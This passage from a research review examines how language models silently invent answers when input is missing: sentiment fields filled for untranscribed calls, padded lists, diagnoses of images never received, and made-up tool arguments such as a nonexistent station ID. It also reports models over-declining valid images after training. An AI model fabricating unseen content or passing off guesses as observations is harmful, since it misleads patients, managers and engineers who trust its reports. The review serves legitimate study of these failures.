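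- In the prose version, the model wrote two to four sentences.
- In the version with escape values, it filled in a JSON form whose fields accepted "insufficient_evidence" or null.
- In the required version, the form demanded a sentiment from a closed list, a minimum number of themes and a representative reaction, with no escape value.

Since the replies were missing, any definite claim about people's opinions was invented. A program scored the forms, and a language model judged the prose. The table gives the percentage of responses with an invented answer, from 40 trials per cell (53 for Claude Opus 4.8 on the two forms).

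| Model | Prose | Form with escape values | Form with required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemma4 26B | 88 | 60 | 100 |
| gemma4 e4B | 65 | 92 | 100 |
| llama3.1 8B | 95 | 100 | 100 |
| llama3.2 3B | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| mistral 7B | 82 | 100 | 100 |
| phi-4 14B | 92 | 98 | 100 |
| qwen2.5 7B | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| qwen3.5 2B | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| qwen3.5 0.8B | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55 | 58 | 0 (refused 40 of 40) |
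| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98 | 90 | 90 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 9 | 13 (refused 39 of 53) |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 0 | 100 |

The result is clearest for GPT-5.5, which invented a reaction once in 40 trials in prose, never with escape values, and every time with required fields. In one case, it reported that opinion was "mixed" and listed three themes from replies it had never seen. Even with a sample this small, chance can't explain the difference between prose (95% confidence interval 0% to 13%) and required fields (91% to 100%). The model could recognise the gap, since it did so in the other two formats.

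Usman concludes that the form itself generally causes hallucination. His table supports this for GPT-5.5 and, to a lesser extent, for gemma4 e4B, which invented a reaction in 65% of its prose answers and 100% of its form answers. But seven of the nine open models already invented one in at least 88% of their prose answers, so a form could raise their rates by at most 12 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did slightly worse in prose than in either form.

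Gemma4 26B invented an answer in 24 of 40 trials (60%) when it had an escape value, compared with 88% in prose and 100% with required fields. The drop from prose is unlikely to be due to chance. These results contradict another claim in the abstract, that all nine open models ignore the escape value.

Claude Haiku 4.5's results are harder to explain. It refused to fill in the required form in all 40 trials and explained in prose why it couldn't do so honestly. When the form offered escape values, however, it filled in the form and invented an answer 58% of the time. Perhaps escape values make the form look like one the model can complete, but Usman doesn't test this. He concludes from the three Claude models that resistance to the form depends on training and that model size doesn't predict it. But the three models differ in many ways, so comparing them can't separate the effect of training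 from that of size.

Usman calls the drawbacks of refusal the "refusal tax." A program that expects JSON and receives a paragraph of prose usually reports an error. Claude Haiku 4.5's explanation may be what the user needs, but unless the developer displays it, the user sees a blank panel or a failed job. Only GPT-5.5 with escape values avoided both invented answers and broken forms in every trial.

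### Which fields hide the gap

Usman's second test resembles the support centre example. It used 20 tickets for calls that nobody had transcribed, and the form asked for the customer's sentiment, the main complaints and a representative quotation. GPT-5.5 again invented nothing in prose or with escape values and failed on every ticket with required fields. Its failures were concentrated in one field:

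| Required field | Type | Tickets with an invented value |
|---|---|---|
| customer_sentiment | closed list | 20 of 20 |
| main_complaints | list with a minimum count | 3 of 20 |
| representative_quote | text | 0 of 20 |

The model wrote "no quote available" in the quotation field. The sentiment field allowed no such answer, and the model entered "frustrated" after reading that the ticket had high priority and three earlier contacts. The quotation results contradict the claim in the paper's abstract that GPT-5.5 quotes customers it never heard.

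A support agent might make the same guess from three earlier contacts, but the model's guess is a silent completion because nothing in the field shows that it was inferred. Someone who opened the whole ticket might become suspicious on seeing "frustrated" next to "no quote available", but a manager looking at a sentiment chart wouldn't see that the quote was missing.

None of the three Claude models invented anything when handling the tickets. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had described the mood of an unseen crowd in 90% of trials, refused to fill in the required form for any of the 20 tickets. Claude Opus 4.8 sometimes returned a JSON object of its own design, with the status "insufficient_data" and a reason, which a program could display if its developer had planned for it. When the tickets included a transcript, the Claude models and GPT-5.5 filled in every field correctly, so the refusals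 were due to the missing transcript. Sonnet's contrasting results mean that a developer can't rely on a test of one form to predict a model's behaviour on another.

The tickets and posts come from templates that Usman wrote, so they may be more uniform than real records. He reached GPT-5.5 and the Claude models through command-line tools, which may add instructions. The prose percentages depend on a language model's judgement, although a second judge agreed with it 93% of the time. These limitations probably don't explain GPT-5.5's jump from 2% to 100%, but they make the smaller differences less certain.

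### Instructions and enforced forms

A developer might try to solve the problem with an instruction, which worked for Mohammadi with prose answers. Usman told six models not to infer sentiment and to say when there was no reaction data. In an earlier version of his prose task, this instruction had reduced invented answers from 39% to 4%. With required fields, it made no difference to GPT-5.5, llama3.1 8B or either gemma4 model. phi-4's rate of invented answers fell from 100% to 0% because it entered null in every field, and Claude Opus 4.8 did well with or without the instruction. Each model had only ten trials, and even ten failures out of ten are compatible with a true failure rate of about 72%.

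In these tests the schema was only in the prompt, so Claude Haiku 4.5 could refuse it. Usman then ran five open models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, under constrained decoding. They invented answers in 98% to 100% of trials without an escape value and in 100% of trials with one. Usman reports that in 203 trials the models never used the escape value for sentiment, themes or the representative reaction, but used it 12 times in a fourth field, for how controversial the post was.

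(Five models with 40 trials each make 200. The other three may be outputs from gemma4 e4B, which Usman says he excluded because its constrained outputs were mostly empty.)

Usman interprets the 12 uses as evidence that the models can write the escape value but avoid it where using it would mean not giving an answer. This goes beyond the data, because nine of the 12 came from qwen2.5 7B and three from llama3.1 8B, while the other three models never used the escape value in any field. The models may also have put most of their probability on another way of declining to answer, which the software then blocked, as in the worked example. The paper doesn't report token probabilities, so it can't rule this out.

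*Repair, Not Improvement* (Lee, 2026) provides evidence that constrained decoding can make models less likely to abstain, even when the list of allowed answers includes abstention. Lee gave three small Qwen3 models requests in English and Korean, each with ten tools to choose from. For 200 of the requests, no tool was suitable and the right answer was "None", which the prompt mentioned and the closed list included. Compared with free writing, constrained decoding lowered the share of correct "None" answers by 8.8 to 29.5 percentage points in four of the six combinations of model and language, and made little difference in the other two. In all six, it made the models better at choosing a tool when one was suitable.

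Part of the loss came from limiting the answer to one line. For the smallest model in English, this limit accounted for 6 of the 29.5 points and the closed list for the other 23.5. In an exploratory analysis, Lee found that the loss rose steeply with the probability the model had put on barred tokens once that probability passed about 48%, but found no clear relation below that. In the worked example, the software bars tokens holding 60% of the probability even after the developer adds the escape value.

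Usman's enforced test covered only small open models, so it doesn't show how GPT-5.5 or the Claude models would behave under their vendors' own enforcement. That enforcement would prevent the refusals in prose that kept Claude Haiku 4.5's score at zero.

### The nearest replication

*Padding to k* (Barali and Paudel, 2026) is the closest thing to a replication. It used 558 real documents and registered its analysis plan in advance. Barali and Paudel asked eight open models to list items such as the requests in an email or the medications in a case report. The schema sometimes required more entries than the document contained. One email contained a single request, but the schema required at least three. Qwen3.5-9B listed the request, a sentence that contained no request, and "Thanks, Alan".

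The table gives the percentage of lists that were too long. The first column covers documents with fewer items than the three or five requested. The second covers documents with no items, where the schema asked for at least one.

| Version of the schema | Too few items | No items |
|---|---|---|
| No minimum | 34.5 | 34.9 |
| Minimum stated in the prompt | 55.4 | 42.3 |
| Minimum enforced | 90.1 | 82.4 |
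| Minimum enforced, "N/A" allowed | 51.0 | 30.0 |

The 90.1% follows almost automatically from the rule, since the software doesn't allow a shorter list. In the more informative last row, the models could write "N/A" and often did. On empty documents, they invented entries slightly less often than with no minimum. This contradicts the claim that open models ignore escape values.

Several differences could explain why these models used the escape value and Usman's mostly did not. Barali and Paudel's prompt told the models to write "N/A" if the information wasn't available, and asked them to find items in a text rather than describe a mood. Most of their models were also larger. Their two smallest, with 0.8 and 2 billion parameters, still produced lists that were too long in 89.6% and 83.0% of cases. Usman's largest open model, gemma4 26B, used the escape value more than his other open models,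 although he couldn't run it under enforcement. The two studies suggest that very small models rarely use an escape value and that larger open models sometimes do. Neither study varied size alone, and Barali and Paudel tested no closed models.

Many of the extra entries would be hard for a reader to spot. Most were real text from the document, like Alan's sign-off, and about half would pass an automatic check that each entry occurs in the source. Provenance information shows where "Thanks, Alan" came from, but a person still has to notice that it isn't a request.

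Qwen3.5-9B produced more padding when it reasoned first. In almost nine out of ten padded outputs, it had noted in its reasoning that the document had too few items. The same failure to act on a detected gap occurs in question answering.

### Repairing a schema

The support centre can repair its form by giving every field a way to stay unanswered:

| Field | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| evidence | not in the form | "transcript" or "metadata_only" |
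| customer_sentiment | "satisfied", "neutral" or "frustrated" | the same three values or "insufficient_evidence" |
| main_complaints | at least one entry | a list of any length, or null |
| representative_quote | text | text or null |

An empty list of complaints means the model read the call and found none, and null means there was no call to read.

The evidence field comes first because OpenAI's system writes fields in the order of the schema, so the model has to record what it was given before it chooses a sentiment. None of these studies tested whether this order helps. The centre's software probably records which calls have transcripts, and it would be safer for that software to fill in the field, or to skip the model when there is no transcript.

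When the input is missing entirely, the forum thread suggests letting the model fill in either the normal form or a short one such as "insufficient_info". OpenAI doesn't allow this choice at the top level of a schema, so the developer has to put it inside a field.

For an untranscribed call, the manager's dashboard might then change as follows. The first version is modelled on GPT-5.5's behaviour in Usman's ticket test.

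| Panel | Original form | Repaired form |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Frustrated | Not known (call not transcribed) |
| Complaints | Details not available | Not known |
| Quotation | No quote available | None |

The difference is greater in a summary of many calls. Suppose the centre had 200 calls last week and transcribed 160, of which 48 had frustrated customers. If the model enters "frustrated" for all 40 untranscribed calls, the dashboard shows 88 frustrated customers out of 200, or 44%. With the repaired form, it can show 48 out of 160, or 30%, with a note that 40 calls are unknown. The developer has to program that note. If the dashboard counts "insufficient_evidence" as neutral, or leaves those calls out without a note, users again can't see that data is missing.

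Whether the repair works depends on the model. When given escape values, GPT-5.5 invented nothing in either of Usman's tests, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 still described the unseen crowd in 90% of trials. A developer can check a model by removing the transcripts from some old records and counting how often it fills in a sentiment anyway. Some existing benchmarks also score empty fields. *ExtractBench* (2026) counts a value as a hallucination if the correct entry is null, although Usman, whose paper came out five months later, writes that benchmarks for structured output score only fields that have an answer. Another benchmark of the same name, *ExtractBench* (2026), which appeared in July, also gives credit for correctly leaving a field empty, so a model can't improve its score by guessing at blank fields.

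For lists, Barali and Paudel advise against setting a minimum when the document determines the number of entries. If a minimum has to stay, the prompt can tell the model to list all available items when there are fewer than the minimum. In their test, this instruction brought padding slightly below the level with no minimum, but the models also missed more real items (24.3% compared with 17.0%). Automatic retries can bring the padding back. Some software sends a form that breaks the schema back to the model with the error message. When Barali and Paudel did this with lists shorter than the minimum, the share of Qwen3.5-9B's lists with too many entries rose from 10.0% to 69.0%. For Kimi K3, a larger open model, it rose from 14.0% to 78.3%. Many of the short lists had been correct, and the retry replaced them with padded lists that passed the check.

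A product can also look for values that the model may have supplied only because the form required them. *Beyond Logprobs* (2026) describes a system that reads each document twice. In one reading the model tries to fill every field, and in the other it lists whatever relevant values it finds, with no fields to fill. If only the first reading produces a value, the system gives that value lower confidence. A dashboard could then show it in grey or send it to a person to check.

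Having the model fill in the same form several times is a weaker check. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) found that models' one-word answers became more alike when the prompt asked for JSON, even when nothing enforced the format. If the same happens with sentiment fields, ten matching answers of "frustrated" may reflect the format more than the call.

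## Images and attachments that never arrived

A failed upload may leave no note that anything is missing, unlike the untranscribed call, whose record contained one. If a patient attaches a photo of a mole and asks what it shows, but the file gets lost on the way, the model receives only the question. As with the pressure column that the clinic's software didn't export, the only sign of the gap is the request itself.

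For *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) at Stanford wrote 200 questions about images, ten in each of 20 categories, and sent them to models with no images attached. The models included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, all from 2025. The team calls a response a *mirage* if it describes visual details without expressing uncertainty or acknowledging that there is no image. A mirage is a silent completion in which the missing value is a whole image.

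The models produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. The team then added an instruction to base statements "on the visual evidence in the data". Developers often use instructions like this because they improve accuracy when there is an image. When given the instruction but no image, most of the models produced mirages 90% to 100% of the time.

The invented details were often precise. Gemini 3 Pro reported a Texas licence plate number, BYR 3342, and a crowd of exactly 98 people. Asked to identify the tissue on a slide, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle. GPT-5 also wrote a full report on a chest X-ray, with separate findings and a conclusion of no acute abnormality. Someone who had photographed a car would notice the wrong licence plate, but a patient who can't read an X-ray can't check the report, and a normal result gives them little reason to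 ask anyone else.

Asadi and colleagues sent these questions through developer programming interfaces. In the chat products, the same families of models acknowledged missing images more often, which suggests that the companies have added safeguards there. But when the team put "Number of attachments: 1" before the question, the chat products produced mirages about as often as the programming interfaces did. Software can easily create the same mismatch by accident if it counts the files a user selected instead of the files that reached the model.

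GPT-5 graded the responses, although it was also one of the models being tested. It counted a response as a mirage unless the response mentioned a missing image or expressed uncertainty. This rule could miss an answer like "Probably a plaque", which expresses uncertainty but doesn't tell the reader that the model had no photograph. It could also wrongly count a safety refusal as a mirage if the refusal didn't mention the image.

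### Two hundred diagnoses

Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose a mole, a heart tracing, a brain MRI, a chest X-ray and a pathology slide, 200 times each. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most common results, but diseases together outnumbered them. Melanoma, carcinoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment came up often.

The prompt steered the model towards a diagnosis by falsely stating that one image was attached and asking for a final diagnosis between two tags. The experiment is therefore better evidence of which conditions Gemini 3 Pro names when it invents an image than of how often a patient would receive a diagnosis based on an invented image.

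Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, offer an explanation for the bias towards disease. They suppose that the model fills in the missing image by averaging over the images that its training data makes likely for that question:

p(answer | question, no image) = Σ p(answer | question, image) × p(image | question).

This is imputation, and each response is one completion drawn from the result. The bias arises because images tend to enter training data when they show something noteworthy. If 60% (an invented figure) of the captioned mole photographs in the training data showed melanoma, a model that filled the gap this way would diagnose melanoma in about 60% of its attempts, however rare melanoma is among actual moles. This explanation fits the pattern in Gemini's answers, but it is an assumption in a derivation, and Ahmed and colleagues did not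 measure it directly.

### Pretending and guessing

A model can answer many questions about an image correctly without receiving the image. Asadi and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 three sets of multiple-choice questions about images, first with the images and then without them. The table uses the paper's accuracy figures and counts of correct answers. The last column shows what random choice would give.

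| Questions | Correct with images | Correct without images | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 61.5% | 43.8% | 20% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 65.5% | 43.9% | 20% |
| MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | 76.0% | 47.9% | 25% |

The prompts for the second run did not mention that the images were missing. In a third run, also without images, the team told the model that the image had been removed and asked for its best guess. Accuracy fell on all three sets. On MMMU-Pro, it fell in 23 of 30 subjects, rose in five and stayed level in two.

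Asadi and colleagues infer that the model has two modes. When nothing in the prompt reveals that the image is missing, the model describes one as though it had it, and in the process picks up hidden patterns in the wording of the questions. It reasons more cautiously from what the question states if the prompt reveals that the image is missing.

Benchmark designers often tell a model to guess when they look for questions it can answer without the image. Whatever caused the drop in accuracy, it suggests that this method misses some of those questions. The two modes remain a conjecture, as the paper acknowledges, because the team did not examine the model's internal workings. The team also made this comparison with only one model, and the added instruction changed three things at once: it disclosed that the image was missing, invited a guess and asked for a written reason. Any of these could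 have lowered accuracy.

The paper also claims that, for every model and benchmark it tested, accuracy without images was greater than the improvement from adding them. The table supports this for GPT-5.1. But by the paper's counts, Gemini 3 Pro scored 32% on the microscopy questions without images and 69% with them, so the improvement of 37 percentage points was greater than its accuracy without images. Its improvement on the medical questions was also greater than its accuracy without images.

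In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked inside two open models for signs of mirages in cases where the model has the image but may not be using it. They labelled a response to an image as mirage-like if the model gave the same answer in similar words without the image, and as genuine if the model said without the image that it couldn't answer. They then trained *probes*, classifiers that, like Wagner's, read internal values, to tell the two groups apart.

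On closely matched questions, linear probes were right 57% to 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier that used only the text of the response scored 45% to 67%. Probes that compared the internal values with and without the image scored 71% to 97%, but they had an advantage because the labels also came from comparing responses with and without the image.

Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest there are two kinds of mirage. In one, the model forms something like a false image internally, and in the other, it answers from patterns in the text. Their main evidence is that the probes worked best on short radiology questions whose text contains few clues to the answer. They present this as a hypothesis and didn't test it by altering the model's internal values to see whether the answers changed.

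### Why other tests found lower rates

Siddharth Vohra, a master's student at Carnegie Mellon University, asked versions of Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini about medical images that he had deliberately left out. *CMU Study Shows LLMs May Invent Information When Missing Key Data* (Sapio, 2026), a university news item, reports that he analysed about 11,700 responses, covering chest X-rays, brain MRIs and skin images for 12 simulated patients. In about 82% of cases the models declined to answer because there was no image, and in the other 18% they invented a diagnosis.

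The diagnosis often depended on who the patient was. Claude diagnosed melanoma in nearly every response to a 65-year-old white man asking about a mole, and GPT-5 named sarcoidosis, a rare inflammatory disease, for about 77% of young Black patients asking about a chest X-ray. It is unclear from the news item whether these shares include the responses in which the models declined. Asking again would help these patients little, because the model would probably repeat the diagnosis, as van Buuren's model repeated "Asian Football Confederation". A patient could see the effect of age or race only by asking the same question with a different one.

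Anthropic has tested for what it calls input hallucinations, in which a model misrepresents what it has received. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a web summary of the company's results for Claude Mythos Preview, describes two sets of 500 prompts. One set asks for tasks that need tools the model doesn't have, such as reading a file or querying a database. The other refers to missing attachments or contains unfilled placeholders, such as a bracketed label where a customer's name should be. The summary gives a non-hallucination rate of 84.8% for Mythos Preview, but this figure covers missing tools as well as missing inputs, so it isn't the model's success rate on missing attachments alone.

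In its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) summarises the honesty tests for a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5. The summary covers tests for invented facts and false claims to have finished a task, but doesn't mention missing attachments. The hub includes only a selection of the tests in each model's full report, so Anthropic may still be testing for them.

Rates of 18% and above 60% can both be accurate because the tests measured different things. Vohra counted only invented diagnoses, while Asadi and colleagues counted any confident answer to a question about an image, including questions about birds and newspapers. Anthropic's set includes unfilled placeholders, which may be easier to notice because they are visible in the text. The model versions may also have differed.

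Two related studies show how much the prompt and the grader matter. Both used blank or unrelated images instead of leaving the image out. In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models each question with four inputs: the right image, a different image from the same field, an image from another field, and a black rectangle. They report mirages as a share of all requests, including those with the right image, so the highest possible rate is 75%. Dividing their figures by 0.75 gives the share of requests with invalid images that each model answered as if the image were valid, which ranged from 76% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 100% for several open models.

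Ahmed and colleagues, whose team overlaps with this one, used the same four kinds of input. Both studies tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, but their results for it were very different.

| Study | Prompt | Grader | Invalid images answered as if valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miah and colleagues | answer directly, without explanation | read only the response | 98% |
| Ahmed and colleagues | answer directly | also knew what the image showed | 90% |
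| Ahmed and colleagues | no such instruction | also knew what the image showed | 45% |

In the second study, instructing the model to answer directly doubled the rate. A model limited to a single letter or a closed-list field cannot report that the image is blank.

The measured rate also depends on the grader. When Ahmed and colleagues scored their models' responses with both kinds of grader, the rates across models were 70% to 98% with the text-only grader and 45% to 88% with the better-informed one. One reason for the gap is that the text-only grader also counts responses that accurately describe the wrong image. These are not silent completions, because the user can see that the model received a different picture. Even the lower figures are probably too high. In a check, human annotators confirmed only about 60% of the responses that the better-informed grader had classed as mirages.

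### Checking the image before releasing an answer

Miah and colleagues built a detector that either releases a model's answer or replaces it with "I cannot answer based on the given image." It uses a second network, CLIP, which processes a picture in 32 layers and scores how well it matches a piece of text. The match between the question and parts of the picture usually grows stronger in the later layers if the picture is relevant, but stays fairly flat if it is unrelated. The detector combines the final match with three measures of how the match changed across the layers.

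On its own, this method let through mirages in 7.5% of all requests. Combining it with other signals, including the model's own judgement of whether the image was relevant, lowered this to between 5.9% and 7.2%, or about 8% to 10% of the invalid images. The full system increased response time by 6.5% in the team's measurements.

The larger drawback is that the detector also withholds good answers. In the best combined result, with Qwen2.5-VL-72B, 11.6% of the detector's decisions were wrong. Invalid images that it let through made up 6.4 percentage points of that, and valid images that it rejected must make up nearly all of the remaining 5.2. Since only a quarter of the test images were valid, the detector withheld roughly one in five of the answers it should have released. The same calculation gives a higher share for the other models.

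The detector was also weak at recognising a wrong image when it was the same kind as the correct one. On one set of chest X-ray questions, the CLIP score was no better than chance at separating the right patient's X-ray from someone else's. A doctor given an answer about the wrong patient's X-ray would therefore often get no warning from this part of the system.

### Training a model to decline

Ahmed and colleagues tried to change the model itself, and they began by asking why ordinary training doesn't prevent mirages. Training reduces a quantity called the *loss*, which measures how badly the model predicts the correct answers. They prove that the best possible model that ignores images has an average loss above that of the best model overall by exactly

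I(A; V | Q),

the information that the image V adds about the answer A once the question Q is known. Suppose that the answer is yes or no and that the image always settles it. If the wording of the question gives no clue, the image adds 1 bit of information. If the wording already makes "yes" 90% likely, the image adds only 0.47 bits, so a model has less to gain from looking at it.

Training data also rarely pairs a question with a blank or mismatched image, so training does little to correct how the model responds to one. After further training on valid images alone, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 96% of invalid images as if they were valid, up from 45%.

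Their method has two stages. The first trains the part of the model that passes image information to the language network, so that it scores the right image for a question above the wrong ones. The second shows the model each question four times, once with the right image and three times with a blank or wrong one, and trains it to decline in those three cases. The team applied this to ten open models, some more than once. Mirage rates on invalid images fell from 45–88% to 3–18%.

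The training also made the models decline more questions about valid images. Ahmed and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B four times with different random settings, and the resulting versions declined between 3.5% and 25% of valid images, compared with 2.6% before training. One version of another model, InternVL3-8B, declined 44%. In general, the versions that produced the fewest mirages declined the most valid images. A developer can adjust this trade-off after training by making the decline response less probable. In one case, this lowered the share of valid images declined from 29% to 10%, while mirages rose to 10%.

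They also compared training with other remedies on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, using a separate set of questions. The trained model in the table is one of the four versions.

| Remedy | Invalid images answered as if valid | Valid images declined |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 2% |
| Instruction to abstain | 7% | 38% |
| Instruction to judge the image first | 1% | 71% |
| Separate image-text detector | 6% | 26% |
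| Probe of the model's internal values | 5% | 38% |
| Training | 6% | 29% |

By these two measures, the separate detector did about as well as training. But the trained model answered 45% of the questions about valid images correctly, compared with 38% for the model with the detector and 55% for the model with neither. Qwen2.5-VL-7B also had the lowest mirage rate of the ten models before any remedy. On most of the others, training beat this detector when both declined the same share of valid images.

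Only someone who runs the model can use a probe, as with Wagner's classifier. Ben-Levi and colleagues built a later type of probe than the one in the table. They didn't test it as a remedy, but Ahmed and colleagues did, and it left about twice as many mirages as a trained model did (13% against 6%, according to the grader that read only the text).

These drawbacks may be largely avoidable for an image that never arrived. When Ahmed and colleagues trained the model with only valid and blank images, it declined every blank image and none of the 500 valid ones, though it still answered 92% of the mismatched images as if they were right. The wrongly declined images in the full method therefore seem to come from teaching the model to recognise mismatched images, which is a much harder task.

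These experiments used black rectangles, and a model may respond differently to a request with no image. Miah and colleagues suggest replacing a missing image with a black one, so that a simple pixel check can reject it before anyone sees the model's answer. In their test, that check caught all 4,751 blank images and wrongly rejected 120 of 14,253 real ones, mostly pictures with very little contrast. A developer could avoid these false rejections by having the software count the images in the request, because a count of zero is certain, unlike a judgement about content.

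### Showing the user what arrived

The patient who asked about a mole can't tell from the answer whether the photograph reached the model. Many of the mirages Asadi and colleagues collected even began with a phrase such as "Based on the image provided". Only the software around the model, which has a record of the files it handled, can reliably show whether the photograph arrived.

The simplest such sign is an *upload indicator*, which shows whether a file reached the company's server. But Asadi and colleagues point out that an image can also disappear later, when a program leaves it out of the request to the model or when one automated agent passes a task to another without the file. A list of received files also reveals these losses if the software builds it from the final request. The table shows what the patient could learn from each display in some hypothetical cases.

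| What went wrong | Answer text | Upload indicator | List of received files |
|---|---|---|---|
| The upload failed | describes a mole | "Upload failed" | "No images" |
| The server lost the file later | describes a mole | "Uploaded" | "No images" |
| The patient chose the wrong photograph | may still describe a mole | "Uploaded" | a small copy of the wrong photograph |
| A size limit cut a 40-page medical file | summarises the file | "Uploaded" | "Pages 1 to 12 of 40" |

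The list gives the user provenance for the whole input. The small copy of the picture is important because a file name such as "IMG_2041" would not reveal the third error. For a scan, the patient's name and the date would be more useful than a picture, since most patients couldn't tell two chest X-rays apart. None of these studies tested whether users notice such a list, so its practical benefit is unknown.

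The count of images received would also need to stay with the answer. A doctor who finds a paragraph about an X-ray in a patient's notes may never have seen the screen where someone requested that paragraph. If the software stores "Images received: 0" with the paragraph, the doctor can see that the model wrote it without receiving an X-ray.

A list of received files can't show whether the model used them. Ben-Levi and colleagues describe mirage-like responses, in which a model has the image but gives much the same answer without it. Asadi and colleagues suggest checking for this by rerunning the request without the image. If the answer hardly changes, the image probably had little influence on it. They report that a system built on such comparisons reduced mirages to zero in a companion study of heart images without losing diagnostic accuracy. However, each comparison requires at least one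 extra request to the model.

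## Tool calls with missing arguments

A list of received files can tell a patient that a photograph never reached the model. A gap is harder to notice when the model fills it in the middle of a task, in text that the user never reads. This can happen with an *agent*, a system in which a language model uses other programs, called *tools*, to carry out a request. A tool call has four steps:

1. The developer describes each tool to the model, including its *arguments*, which are the values the tool needs in order to run.
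2. The model writes a call, such as `quality_report(station="S4", weeks=1)`.
3. Software runs the tool with those values and adds the result to the model's input.
4. The model makes another call or writes an answer.

The user usually sees only the model's answer. If a request doesn't supply an argument that a tool needs, the model can ask for it, look it up with another tool, or make up a value. Software can easily detect a missing required argument, but an invented value of the right type looks like any other. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents, therefore puts missing arguments and invented values in separate error classes. A missing argument breaks the rules for calling the tool, while a value "not grounded in context" can occur in a call with the right tool and format.

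### The bonding station

*The Semantic Training Gap* (Chethan, 2026) describes an agent that ran on Qwen3-32B, an open model, and answered questions about a simulated factory. A user asked for trends in non-conformances, or failures to meet a specification, at the bonding station, whose identifier in the factory's records is S4. The user didn't give that identifier, and the tool accepted any text, so the model searched the database for "BOND-1".

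No station has that identifier, so the query returned no rows. The agent took this to mean there were no failures and reported that the station's quality was excellent. In fact, the station had the highest rate of non-conformance reports on the line that week.

An empty result could mean that the station had no failures or that it didn't exist, and the query didn't distinguish the two. The user couldn't tell which was true, because "BOND-1" appeared only in the query. If the answer had said "no records found for station BOND-1", an engineer who knew the line could have spotted the mistake.

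Chethan also writes that the agent's response cited excessive curing temperatures and included a chart of failure types. Neither could have come from an empty result, so either the model invented them too or the account combines more than one response.

Chethan then tested the same model on 72 questions, one for each of 12 tools in each of six simulated industries. The questions used everyday names such as "the bonding station". In one condition, the tools accepted any text as an identifier. In the other, they accepted only identifiers from the site's configuration, as a closed-list field would, and the model also received information about what each one meant.

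| Identifiers accepted | Calls | Invented identifiers | Correct results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any text | 72 | 31 (43%) | 14 (19%) |
| Only those on the list | 72 | 0 | 72 (100%) |

The paper is inconsistent about the other 27 calls in the first row. Its results table counts them as valid queries that returned nothing, separate from the 31 with invented identifiers. But according to the text, 27 of the 31 calls with invented identifiers returned nothing and the other four caused database errors, which leaves another 27 calls unexplained. Either way, only 14 calls gave a correct result, and in those the model happened to guess the right identifier.

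The list almost guarantees the zero in the second row, since the model couldn't write "BOND-1". The 72 correct results are better evidence, because the model could still have picked the wrong station. Chethan acknowledges that a list without the added information would probably have prevented most of the inventions, and the experiment didn't test one.

Every question also had a matching entry on the list. If an engineer asked about a painting station that the plant doesn't have, and the list ran from S1 to S6 with no option for "none of these", the model might choose a real but wrong station. The query would then return real data, which the engineer would have less reason to suspect than an empty result.

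Chethan's system also checks each identifier before the query runs. It rejects "BOND-1" and returns the valid options. The agent then tries again with S4. Results can include the station's identifier, so a developer could display it beside the answer.

### Defaults, inferences and inventions

A station's identifier has one right value, but many arguments don't. Suppose that on Wednesday 7 October 2026 someone tells an agent, "Book a table at Rossi's for me and my wife on Friday." The agent calls a booking tool with these arguments:

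| Argument | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| restaurant | Rossi's | stated in the request |
| party_size | 2 | "me and my wife" |
| date | 9 October | "Friday" and today's date |
| seating | any | default in the tool's description |
| time | 19:00 | none |

The seating value is a *default*, which the tool's description supplies for users who state no preference. The party size and the date are *inferences*, because the input determines them without stating them. The time is an *invention*, and the only silent completion here, because the tool requires a time, nothing in the input determines it, and the model chose a common hour for dinner.

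The same value can belong to a different category if the input changes. If the agent can see a calendar with dinner at 19:00 on most Fridays, 19:00 is an inference, though a weaker one than the party size. If the tool's developer had written "default: 19:00" in the description, it would be a default. A default is harmless only if the user would accept it, so the couple could still end up with a table at an hour they can't make.

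Strict graders accept a value only if the user or an earlier tool result supports it. *CAST* (Saeidi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to check each call before it runs and reject those that rest on unsupported assumptions, break a rule or use the wrong tool. Under the grading prompt in *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026), the agent may use only information from the user or from earlier results, but it may omit optional arguments. A grader that followed this prompt literally would fail the booking if the agent wrote "any" under seating but pass it if the agent left seating out, although the restaurant would receive the same booking.

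Graders can also wrongly fail a call for omitting an optional argument. *VerifierBench* (2026) describes an automatically generated checker that did this to a DNA-analysis call. The tool's description gave a default for the argument, but the checker treated the omission as an empty value.

The person booking the table probably doesn't want a question about seating, and an agent that asked about every unstated value would save little effort. The argument for strictness is stronger when a mistake, such as refunding the wrong purchase, is hard to undo. But Saeidi and colleagues got mixed results when they added the checker to their larger agent. Its success rate rose from 9.5% to 20.5% on airline tasks and from 30.6% to 38.9% on telecom tasks, barely changed on retail tasks, and fell from 37.5% to 32.5% on telehealth tasks. The checker looks for several kinds of error, so these figures don't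 isolate the effect of rejecting unstated values.

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer more direct evidence on defaults in *Judges Follow the Reference*. They asked seven models to judge argument values and set each model's threshold so that it accepted 80% of all correct values. On a benchmark of single requests, the models accepted correct defaults 14 to 51 percentage points less often than correct values that appeared in the conversation, even though the tool description they were given stated the default. The lower acceptance rate was unwarranted on this benchmark, where 77% of the default values were right, compared with 75% of the values from the conversation.

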